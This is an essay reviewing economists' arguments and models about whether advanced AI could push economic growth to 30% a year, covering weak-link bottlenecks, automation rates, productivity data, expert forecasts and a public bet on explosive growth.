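Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones), in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, thought 30% growth very unlikely. Davidson had argued that growth rose tenfold before, from 0.3% to 3%, so it could rise tenfold again, to 30%. Benjamin Jones objected that the ratio depends on the starting point. A rise to 3% would be hundredfold from 0.03% and infinite from zero, so the same reasoning could justify almost any forecast. History clearly shows an increase of about three percentage points.

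Davidson agreed that this weakened his argument, but pointed out that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed 3% growth in the same way. Together, these points seem to me to show only that history gives little reason to expect 30% growth and no good reason to rule it out.

If income per person grew 30% a year, it would rise about 14-fold in a decade and 250-billion-fold in a century. Benjamin Jones found a decade of such growth more plausible than a sustained run, and Davidson agreed that it becomes less plausible the longer it lasts.

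Even a decade would mean replacing buildings and equipment very quickly. Benjamin Jones points out that self-driving cars can replace drivers, but adding more of them doesn't get anyone across town faster. Faster travel would take a new kind of vehicle, and probably new infrastructure. Davidson replied that incomes can rise a long way without new kinds of goods. World income averages about $10,000 a person, while some people spend more than $1 million a year. Raising everyone to $1 million a year would be a hundredfold increase, which would take about 18 years at 30% growth.

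Benjamin Jones answered that poor countries often stay poor because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and he saw no account of how AI would fix these. But Davidson's point also applies to rich countries. At 30% growth a year, income per person would rise from $50,000 to $1 million in about 11 years, although AI can't multiply some of what rich people buy, such as houses in the best locations.

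Research could also run into delays that extra intelligence doesn't remove. Benjamin Jones notes that if an AI needs a bigger particle collider to test its theories, everyone has to wait for the collider. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, Erdil's co-author, disagreed about how much this matters. Clancy pointed to diseases that take time to progress and rockets that take time to build. Besiroglu replied that researchers could test many rocket designs at once, plan experiments better and replace some experiments with simulations. Clancy found these replies speculative.

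Delays from slow experiments lower λ in the growth model, because extra researchers achieve less. With s at 0.1, growth would still accelerate unless λ/β fell from a third to below 0.1. Even if delays held technological progress to its present pace of about 1% a year, fully automating production could raise growth to around 10%. Slow experiments are therefore a better argument against 30% growth than for a return to 2%.

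Energy and land seem to limit how long explosive growth could last more than whether it could start. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching Earth carries about 1,000 times the energy people use, and that built-up land covers about 1.5% of habitable land. Output could therefore grow nearly a hundredfold with no gains in efficiency, enough for a little over 15 years of growth at 30% a year. The speed of construction is less certain. China sustained growth of about 10% a year while catching up with richer countries, so 30% would require building about three times as fast.

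Regulation could also slow growth, and Benjamin Jones expects displaced workers and owners of older equipment to demand it. Davidson replied that one willing region would be enough, because others would copy it or fall behind. A region with a tenth of world output, growing at 30% while the rest grew at 3%, would produce as much as the rest combined in about nine years.

Erdil and Besiroglu add that England banned exports of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers and still failed to stop its industrial technology from leaving the country. But rules about who may treat patients or approve buildings apply within a country, where they are easier to enforce, so the English example is weak evidence about how quickly any one country would put AI to use.

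### Where Clancy and Besiroglu disagreed

For their debate, Clancy and Besiroglu defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, lasting at least a decade. Clancy took this to mean growth of about 20% a year per person. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% once AI can do most or all human tasks. He thought there was about an 80% chance of such AI this century, which gives a combined chance of 52%. Clancy put the chance of explosive growth at 10% to 20% given such AI.

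Clancy expected different obstacles to matter in different industries, such as materials in one and training data or regulation in another. He thought no single obstacle would be enough, but that together they would be a persistent drag. Besiroglu thought that much more research effort and much larger financial rewards for removing obstacles would overcome many of them. By the end he considered anything from 25% to 75% reasonable.

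They also disagreed about how far to trust growth models outside the conditions economists built them to explain. Clancy accepted the models as evidence that growth would be faster, but not as a guide to how much faster. Besiroglu thought that the agreement between several models, together with past accelerations, made it just as hard to be confident that growth would not explode. Clancy's caution about the numbers seems justified, since the models' results change so much with the cost of an AI worker and the returns to research. But he agreed that the feedback loop would work if machines could do everything. Much of the gap between his odds and Besiroglu's comes from his doubt that AI would quickly take over the remaining human tasks.

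## Could the tasks left to people keep growth near 2%, and what do the data show?

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries whose productivity grows quickly often end up as a smaller part of the economy. Machines made food cheap, for example, but people don't eat ten times as much when food costs a tenth as much, so farming's share of GDP fell towards zero. Spending shifted to things that were still expensive to produce, including many services. Growth then depends more and more on the activities that improve slowly. If AI leaves some necessary work to people, everything AI does well could also shrink as a share of the economy.

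### How steady automation can produce steady growth

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, 2019) puts Baumol's effect into a growth model. Output depends on many tasks, each of which can be done by people or machines. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is above 1, plenty of one task can replace another. If it is below 1, production needs every task, and the slowly improving ones become bottlenecks, which Charles Jones calls weak links.

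Suppose machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The same number of workers then concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks, so each of those tasks gets more workers. In the long run, output per person grows at

growth rate = automation rate / (1 − σ)

If σ is 1/2 and 1% of the remaining tasks are automated each year, growth is 2%. An economy that started with no automation would still be growing at 2% after 150 years, when machines would do about 78% of tasks. Workers would keep a large share of income, because their tasks stay expensive while everything else gets cheap. Capital's share settles at 35%, its US average since 1950, if people save 20% of output, 5% of machines wear out each year, and $100 of machines can produce $100 of output a year when nothing else is scarce. Both Kaldor facts can therefore hold in an economy that is automating nearly everything.

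In the same example, though, machines become the scarce input once automation passes 7.5% of the remaining tasks a year, and growth can't rise above 15% unless the machines get better. Aghion and colleagues also acknowledge that growth stays steady in their model only if automation is the sole kind of progress. If existing machines improve too, growth generally won't stay constant.

Their model can produce a singularity, but if σ is below 1, machines have to take over every research task, because even a small share left to people would hold back the rest. If people still make the goods, β also has to be below 1, far lower than the economy-wide estimate of about 3.

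Partial automation is enough to make growth explode if σ is exactly 1. With β at 3 and machines doing the same share of tasks in production and research, this happens once that share passes 75%. Davidson and his co-authors assume σ is 1 in their 2026 innovation-network model.

Some bottlenecks might remain even after full automation. Thermodynamics limits the efficiency of a power station however clever its designer is. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated.

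### What would unlimited AI output be worth?

With σ at 1/2, total output Y follows a simple rule:

1/Y = a/Y₁ + b/Y₂

Y₁ is the output of the tasks AI can do, Y₂ is the output of all other tasks, and a and b are fixed weights. In a competitive economy, each term's fraction of the right-hand side equals that group's share of spending. If AI makes Y₁ unlimited, the first term falls to zero. If the tasks AI can do previously had a share x of spending, the right-hand side shrinks to 1 − x of its former size, so output is multiplied by 1/(1 − x).

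For other values of σ, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) raises this multiple to the power σ/(1 − σ). The table gives the resulting output as a multiple of its starting level.

| Share of the economy that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% (roughly software) | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
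| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Unlimited software would make the United States about 2% richer if σ is 1/2. Most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour run from 0.3 to 0.7, but Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. They argue that σ must be lower than those estimates, which include the effect of machines taking over new tasks. Conversable Economist reports an example from Jones's 2026 journal article in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by only 19%, which corresponds to a σ of 0.2. The same change would double GDP if σ were 1/2, so a fairly small disagreement about σ changes the forecast greatly.

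These multiples also assume that workers don't change tasks. If people initially did all the tasks and then moved from the automated ones to the rest, each remaining task would have 1/(1 − x) times as many workers. With σ at 1/2, output would rise by that factor again. It would grow fourfold instead of twofold with half of all tasks automated, and a hundredfold instead of tenfold with 90% automated. Software engineers would need time to retrain as electricians, so this second gain would take longer and would probably be smaller in practice.

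The speed of automation matters as much as its extent. Doubling output adds about 7% a year to growth if it takes 10 years, but only 1.4% if it takes 50. A tenfold gain adds about 12% a year over 20 years and less than 5% over 50. To add an average of 30% a year, a tenfold gain would have to arrive in under nine years.

### How fast has automation been?

No statistical agency records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector they studied and estimate how much of each task machines did, decade by decade. On these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. This means machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

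They then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken on another task. Total factor productivity actually grew 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. In their calculation, 87% of that growth would have been lost, because better machines don't help much in an economy that still needs people for two thirds of its tasks.

The 87% depends heavily on ChatGPT's dates, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic" measurement. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the method no longer shows that machines improved much faster than people, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth. The 87% also falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 instead of 0.3.

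But if the estimates are roughly right, growth stayed near 2% while the share of tasks done by machines rose from a third to four fifths. In that case, the 2% record is evidence of how an economy grows when it automates 1.7% of its remaining tasks a year, but much weaker evidence of how it would grow if it automated them ten times as fast.

Jones and Tonetti also simulated a future in which automation and research speed each other up. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the current trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some tasks always need people. This faster simulation starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the long-run trend, so its dates are too early for an economy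 that hasn't yet sped up.

Jones's slides from May 2026 hardly change the slow case. In the fast case, which he calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth now reaches 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040, compared with just under 10% for 2040 in the March paper.

The slow case has three versions. In one, machines eventually do everything and growth explodes. In another, 3% of tasks always need people, and growth eventually falls to about 0.5%. In the third, the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and growth climbs very slowly towards 19% a year. The paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. If the model is right, we can't tell from steady growth today whether an explosion will follow.

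### Would faster automation remove the bottlenecks?

Bayesian Investor, replying to Jones and Tonetti in the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), accepts their reasoning about weak links but expects AI to remove the human ones soon. After that, σ between human and automated tasks would no longer matter. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep looking after confused dementia patients and rewiring renovated buildings for several decades. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030, and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040.

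By Jones and Tonetti's figures, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. To cut that to 1% by 2040, machines would have to take over about 17% of the remaining tasks each year, ten times the historical rate. With σ at 0.3, the formula for steady automation then gives growth of about 25% a year, if factories can build the machines quickly enough. The blogger's main evidence for such a jump is AI's rapid progress on computer-based tasks, and it is much less certain that this progress will carry over to physical work.

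Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the model's design, based on an earlier draft. One objection is that new ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. This is reasonable, but those rewards have long existed. Care and teaching have been expensive for decades, and inventors still haven't found a way to do them without people.

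Coey also notes that the model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no digital workers that investment can multiply. Adding digital workers could remove the main drag on growth, but only if they can do the bottleneck tasks. Because Jones and Tonetti base their parameters on data from the past several decades, the model could also miss a change that began in the past few years. Coey concedes that suggesting such extensions is far easier than building them.

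Growth could also be fast for a time while many tasks still need people. Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* reports that the GATE model predicts 12% growth in world output once machines do 40% of tasks, even after allowing for uncertain investors and workers who are slow to change jobs. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the arithmetic of weak links. With σ at 1/2, unlimited output of tasks worth 40% of the economy multiplies total output by 1.7, or by 2.8 if workers move to the remaining tasks. Those increases would allow between four and nine years of 12% growth.

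### Signs of an approaching singularity

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs of an explosion in existing data. In his model, computers and software can gradually replace labour, with an elasticity of 1.25. As they get cheaper, businesses buy so much more of them that capital's share of income rises, and growth accelerates even though the pace of invention stays the same. According to *Failed Singularity Model*, an Overcoming Bias blog post about an early version of the paper, Nordhaus listed six predictions and found that the data contradicted four of them. For instance, productivity growth was slowing when it should have been speeding up. He concluded that a singularity was not near, by which he meant not before 2100.

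Newer figures are available for some signs of this kind. The productivity figures come from *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), which the economist Chad Syverson wrote for the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy organisation. The other two rows use data from Jones and Tonetti.

| Sign | What Nordhaus's kind of model predicts | US figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth of output per hour | Speeds up | 1.5% a year in the 2010s, about 2.2% since mid-2022 |
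| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | 33% in 2000, 42% in 2023 |
| Computers' share of income | Rises | 4.3% at the dot-com peak, 3.0% more recently |

Capital's share is rising, but at its pace since 2000 it would take about another 150 years to reach 100%. The fall in computers' share is the best evidence here that σ is below 1. Businesses use far more computing power than they did in 2000, yet a smaller share of income pays for it. The data on computers' share end before much of the current boom in data centres, so the share may have risen since.

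The tests are better at detecting a gradual takeover by computers than an explosion that begins when machines take over the last human tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulations, the growth rate would show almost no sign of an explosion for decades.

### Is AI already raising productivity?

If productivity grew 2.2% a year instead of 1.5% for a decade, income per person would be 7% higher at the end. Productivity grew even faster from 1995 to 2004, at nearly 3% a year, and that didn't permanently change the 2% trend. Syverson doubts that AI started the recent pickup, because when the pickup began, AI investment was still small and Americans were already changing jobs and starting businesses at higher rates.

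Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach much the same view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper. They find that AI's effect on total productivity appears small so far and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, but they still expect large and lasting effects later.

Syverson also checked whether productivity growth had sped up more in the sectors that use AI most, such as information and finance. It had, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. The relationship was more than twice as strong without retail, where productivity rose sharply despite little use of AI, but he warns against dropping a sector just because it doesn't fit the pattern.

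Official figures may also miss some early gains. When a company pays its staff to reorganise work around AI, the cost appears in its accounts at once, but statisticians don't count the improved organisation as output. Syverson's earlier research with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock found that this kind of undercounting could last well over a decade. The present figures are therefore weak evidence against a later acceleration, but they also give little reason to expect one.

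Progress in AI itself is a possible exception. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year, and measurements by the evaluation group METR showing that new models can complete increasingly long software tasks. But one fast-moving sector can have very little effect on overall growth. In Jones and Tonetti's data, total factor productivity in the computer industry grew 12.8% a year from 1987 to 2017, while US income growth stayed near its old trend. For AI to have a larger effect, progress in software would have to spread to work that people still do.

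### What do forecasters expect?

The experts in the survey that Davidson used in 2021 forecast average growth of 2.1% a year. Jones and Tonetti cite two forecasts specifically about AI. Daron Acemoglu expects it to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, in a reply, estimate a gain of 0.7 points. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists higher estimates from 2023, including 1.5 points from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from Martin Baily, Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. Even 2.8 extra points would leave US income growth below 5%.

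Some people in the AI industry expect far more. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and so has a commercial interest in the question, has suggested 10% to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* raises the possibility of 30% or more within a decade. The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas consider double-digit growth in advanced economies extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years, according to a short notice of their essay, OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*

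Moll has also bet against explosive growth. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if US income per person, adjusted for inflation, rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year by the end of 2033. Measuring from the previous peak excludes rebounds from recessions. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho, odds that imply a 20% chance of such growth.

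Five people's willingness to bet is weak evidence about the probability. The fast-growth side also has a reason to want generous odds, because it would collect its winnings when everyone was already much richer and extra money mattered less. It wins only if growth takes off sooner than in Jones's "Moore's Law Everywhere" simulation, where growth reaches only 13% in 2040.
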